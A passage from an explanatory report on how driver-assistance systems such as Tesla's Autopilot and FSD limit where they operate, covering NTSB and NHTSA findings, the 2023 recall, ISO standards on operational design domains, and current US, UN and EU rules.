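In its 2017 report, the NTSB argued that limits on use matter as much for Level 2 systems as for more advanced ones, because Level 2 systems can handle fewer situations. It asked six manufacturers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to build in safeguards that restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is paying attention. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers had built in those safeguards. It also recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes along with the miles driven on each system, which would have given researchers the mileage data they still lack.

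The IIHS had taken the same position in 2016, when it told NHTSA in comments quoted by the NTSB that driving automation systems "should self-enforce their use within the operational design domain".

Tesla's September 2016 update used the type of road to time warnings, but not to decide whether Autopilot could run. On a preferred road at more than 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if the car was following another vehicle. The Williston car had at one point gone almost six minutes between alerts without detecting the driver's hands. Two minutes was still long enough for a car at 74 mph to travel about 2.5 miles. A UN rule for lane-keeping systems, then due to take effect in early 2018, required a warning after 15 seconds and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

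### Mountain View: a crash on the right kind of road

The NTSB returned to the subject after a crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot was travelling on the US 101 freeway when it moved left into the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit ramp. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot steering into the gore because of the system's limitations, and to the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

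A limit on road type would have made no difference here. The relevant hard constraint was on lane markings, and the software seems to have registered it as met. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the system lost the lane lines and followed other lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact it picked up a "high-confidence" line again, but by then the car was in the gore and the software was tracking the lines along the gore's edges. The same error that misdirects the steering can therefore also cause the check on whether the car is within its limits to fail.

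The Mountain View crash strengthens the case for watching the driver more closely and shows that enforcing a limit on which roads Autopilot can be used on would not have been enough. The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech* reports the NTSB's finding that Tesla defined an operational design domain for Autopilot but did not prevent drivers from using the system outside it. The agency reclassified Tesla's response to both 2017 recommendations as unacceptable, according to ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*.

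Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021 that Tesla had sent no formal response in four years. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reported that the other five manufacturers had all described what they would do, though this does not show that they enforced any limits. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Homendy objected to Tesla giving more drivers access to FSD before it had dealt with "the very design shortcomings" behind earlier fatal crashes.

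### Why NHTSA would not check the limits

NHTSA (2020) told the NTSB that a method for verifying such safeguards would be "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology on sale. An operational design domain has many dimensions, including speed, road, weather, light and traffic. Level 2 systems differ widely, and manufacturers change them through software updates. US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable, and NHTSA saw no practical way to write one test for every system and condition. It also said that if a system ran only on mapped public roads, testers could not safely examine some of its behaviour on a track. The agency wrote that drivers of Level 2 cars had to stay fully engaged anyway, and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation.

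These objections are strong for fog, which testers cannot schedule and which varies in density, but weak for road type. A tester could drive to a highway with crossroads and try to switch the system on, which would take a few minutes and involve no hazard. NHTSA argued against a single method that covers everything, but did not explain why it could not begin with road type, the limit that Tesla had left unenforced at Williston and Delray Beach.

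In the same letter, NHTSA wrote that it had not found grounds for a defect investigation of Autopilot. It opened one in August 2021, less than 14 months later.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA's investigators looked at 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

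| Type of crash | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| Left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | 31% |
| Left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 24% |

The crashes on slippery roads are the clearest evidence about soft constraints. Tesla's software let drivers use Autopilot in low-traction conditions outside the company's recommendations, and NHTSA found that they did. The agency concluded that Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged was "not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities", and that this mismatch had led to foreseeable misuse. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role. NHTSA had accepted Tesla's safeguards against misuse in 2017, so these findings reversed its position and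 brought it close to the NTSB's diagnosis.

Tesla's remedy differed from the one the NTSB had proposed. In December 2023 the company recalled just over two million cars for a software update. The update made warnings larger, increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended the system for a week if the driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also let drivers choose to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, so that an accidental turn of the wheel would cancel both steering and cruise control.

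NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy for Autopilot use off the highway as stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs. Drivers could still use the system off the highway. Tesla's own wording, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, is broader and adds checks whenever the car is outside controlled-access highways. Through traffic on US-27A had no light or stop sign at the Williston crossing, so if the stricter checks applied only near traffic controls, they would not have affected the driver there.

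NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, received the update, but this figure does not measure whether the update worked. NHTSA had opened a follow-up inquiry in April 2024 because of 20 crashes in updated cars, including nine frontal collisions and six crashes on slippery roads. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse. Testers could switch off the single-pull setting while driving.

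NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, because twenty crashes cannot show whether it helped unless the distance driven is also known. No result of the inquiry was publicly known by early December 2026.

Tesla ended Autopilot in the United States in January 2026, a month after a California judge ruled that the name misled buyers, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). FSD (Supervised), which Tesla still sells, is meant for city streets as well as freeways, so the stated domain no longer excludes crossroads, a limit Tesla never enforced. Whether this change makes drivers safer depends on how reliably FSD detects crossing traffic.

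### Writing the domain down

SAE International's definition of an operational design domain lets manufacturers describe their limits in their own words. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides a common vocabulary. It groups conditions into scenery, such as road type, junctions and lane markings; environmental conditions, such as rain, fog and light; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the car's own speed.

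A structured description exposes vague terms. "Highway" could mean almost any main road, but an engineer can check a map for "no junctions or driveways at road level, and entry by ramps only". Neither US-27A nor the road at Delray Beach could qualify under that wording.

Conditions also affect one another, so a list of separate limits may be too strict or too loose. Suppose a car can see 60 metres in fog and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the system reacts in half a second, the stopping-distance formula gives a safe speed of about 22 metres per second (49 mph). If the system may miss the hazard and an inattentive driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, the safe speed drops to 15 metres per second (34 mph). A sensible domain would lower the permitted speed as visibility falls, and lower it further for a Level 2 car whose driver is the backup.

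The writer also has to decide how to treat conditions the description does not mention. Allowing them makes every omission a risk for the driver, while forbidding them prevents the car from driving in many harmless situations. Tesla's manual took the permissive approach, since it gave examples of where the system might fail and warned that there were others.

### Hazards that arise without a fault

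Nothing on the Williston car was broken. ISO 26262, the traditional safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a short circuit. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, including those from misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It uses the term "safety of the intended functionality" to mean that these hazards have been reduced to a reasonable level.

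Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for insufficiencies in the design, such as software that recognises vehicles mainly from behind. They also look for triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that expose an insufficiency and make it dangerous, such as a truck crossing the road. They then classify situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
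|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car on a clear freeway | A truck crossing ahead of a 2015 Model S |
| Unknown | Odd scenes that the car would handle safely if it met them | Triggering conditions that nobody has thought of |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can shrink the known area by improving the design or restricting where the system runs. They have to search for new triggering conditions in tests, simulations and records of cars in use to shrink the unknown area. Once they find a condition, it becomes part of the known area and they have to deal with it.

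A restriction reduces how often a system encounters a hazard but does not improve its detection. In an earlier example, a vehicle cut across the car's path once every 100,000 miles, and a system that never braked for such vehicles had one collision per 100 million miles. If the same system ran only on freeways, and a vehicle cut across there once every 10 million miles, it would have one collision per 10 billion miles.

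ISO 21448 did not exist in 2016, so judging Tesla by the standard's procedures would be unfair. But the main facts it asks engineers to consider were available. The industry knew that braking systems missed crossing vehicles, and Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot.

### Checking the limits on the move

A car that enforces its domain must keep comparing current conditions with the stated ones. Road type is among the easiest conditions to check because the map shows it far ahead. If a freeway ends in a kilometre, a car at 30 metres per second has 33 seconds to alert the driver and hand over. The check can go wrong where a local road runs beside a freeway, since a small error in position could match the car to the wrong road on the map.

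The software can calculate when a bend will turn the car towards a low sun, which may cause glare, but not whether cloud will cover the sun or dirt on the windscreen will scatter the light. Weather reports can warn of fog in a region without locating each patch of it, and dust from a field may arrive without warning. The car has to detect these conditions with its sensors, and it needs to judge visibility by something other than the driving software's confidence, which was high at Mountain View just before the impact. One option is to measure how far away the cameras can still pick out lane markings and compare that with the car's stopping distance.

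A monitor also needs a margin. Suppose a system must see at least 100 metres ahead to drive safely. If the handover starts when visibility falls to 100 metres, the car is already at the edge of its ability. Starting at 150 metres leaves some time. Resuming only when visibility reaches a higher threshold, say 200 metres, keeps the system from switching on and off repeatedly in patchy fog.

What the car does next depends on who is responsible for driving. A Level 2 car can warn the driver and hand over control, but doing so abruptly when the driver isn't watching may be worse than continuing slowly. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver of a Level 3 car generally has ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. SAE International expects a Level 4 system to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably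 safe.

In ten seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres. If its sensors recognise a fog bank 200 metres ahead, it enters the fog in less than seven seconds, with the system still driving. Slowing down at once solves much of the problem. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car would reach 15 metres per second after about 113 metres, well before the fog. In its July 2026 letter about FSD, NHTSA asked Tesla whether the car slows, brakes or steers at or before the moment the system disengages.

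Stopping is not always safe either. If a driver ignored every warning, the Williston car would, as a last resort, stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Hart called this very troubling on a high-speed road, because other drivers would get no warning of a stopped car. He argued that automation needs a "graceful exit" for when something goes wrong. In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes, which shows that the danger is real, whatever made them stop.

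### What the rules require now

The United States has no performance standard for Level 2 systems or for monitoring their drivers, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. It also has no federal requirement for companies to manage safety risks when they test driverless cars on public roads. Companies may send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, but the agency does not evaluate it. Some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA relies largely on its power to act against defects after cars are on the road, and on the crash reports that companies must file. In October 2025 the agency began auditing Tesla because many of the company's reports came several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

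UN rules, which the European Union and many other countries apply, go further. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, allows Level 3 lane keeping only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The NTSB wanted this kind of enforced limit for Level 2, but the regulation applies it to Level 3 systems, which monitor the road in place of the driver.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Manufacturers must support it with simulation,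 track tests and road tests, and must keep monitoring the cars afterwards, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The same page reports that Japan's representative told the forum the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

This approach avoids NHTSA's problem of writing one test for every system, since each manufacturer has to show that its own limits work. It also makes the stated domain more important, because a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within that domain, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT. A manufacturer that states a narrow domain has less to prove, provided the car stays inside it. The first version of the rules contains no standard vocabulary for describing a domain, so regulators may find it hard to compare different manufacturers'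 limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists that vocabulary among the topics the working group has left for later.

The main test of Europe's rules for Level 2 cars is FSD (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving there. Popa reported that the Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that EU approval would bring hands-off driving to cities and rural roads based on one country's decision.

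EU member states did not vote at two committee meetings after the Dutch approval, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026). They may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must first make further safety changes.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch authority approved Tesla's request to cut how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, this hard constraint lowers the highest speed from 75 to 55 km/h and cuts the braking distance from that speed by almost half, which a warning in the manual could not guarantee.

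### Which limits would have helped

| Crash | Enforced limit to roads with ramps only | Enforced limit on light or weather |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Autopilot unavailable | No effect on a clear afternoon |
| Mountain View, 2018 | No effect on a freeway | Probably no effect, since the software followed the wrong lines |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Autopilot unavailable | Autopilot unavailable only if limited to daylight |
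| FSD crashes in glare, fog or dust | Would not address the cause | Depends on detecting the condition in time |

A limit on weather would not have switched Autopilot off at Williston, and neither would any ordinary limit on light, because the sun was high and behind the car. Tesla's explanation of a white trailer against a bright sky is little help in defining a domain, since a rule against bright skies would switch the system off on most fine days. A rule against crossroads, however, would have kept Autopilot off this road.

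Making Autopilot unavailable might not have saved the driver. He would have had to steer, which makes it hard to look away for long, but inattentive drivers also crash cars without automation. If Tesla had blocked only Autosteer, cruise control would still have kept his speed at 74 mph.

### Who should enforce a limit

Tesla says its systems assist a driver, who must always pay attention and has been told to. SAE International's scheme supports this position, and so did NHTSA for years. There is also a practical argument for it, because a driver can judge things that no map contains, such as a local festival or a flooded lane. A strict lock-out would also take lane keeping away from people who use it carefully on quiet rural roads, though nobody has measured how many crashes such use prevents.

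This position relies on people to watch a machine that nearly always works, and the NTSB cites decades of research showing that they do this badly. A driver who has had no trouble on roads with crossings has little reason to believe the manual, and may assume a road is suitable because the system runs there. NHTSA's review of 467 crashes makes it hard to argue that warnings were enough for Autopilot. The NTSB and IIHS have the better argument when a car can check a limit reliably and cheaply, as it could with road type in 2016.

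This argument is harder to apply to glare and dust. A manufacturer cannot enforce a limit that its car cannot detect, and a driver may notice fog before the software does. The car and driver therefore have to share responsibility, with the car slowing early when its view worsens and the driver watching for what it misses. A manufacturer whose car cannot reliably recognise these conditions could add another sensor or lower the permitted speed.

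Koopman and others object that no list of conditions can be complete, because unexpected things happen on roads. This is a good reason not to treat a written domain as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to enforce one, since a limit on road type also excludes many hazards that nobody thought of. An engineer who restricts a system to freeways does not have to foresee every vehicle, animal or parade that might cross a country highway. The car or its driver still has to notice hazards on the freeway itself, such as a mattress in the lane.
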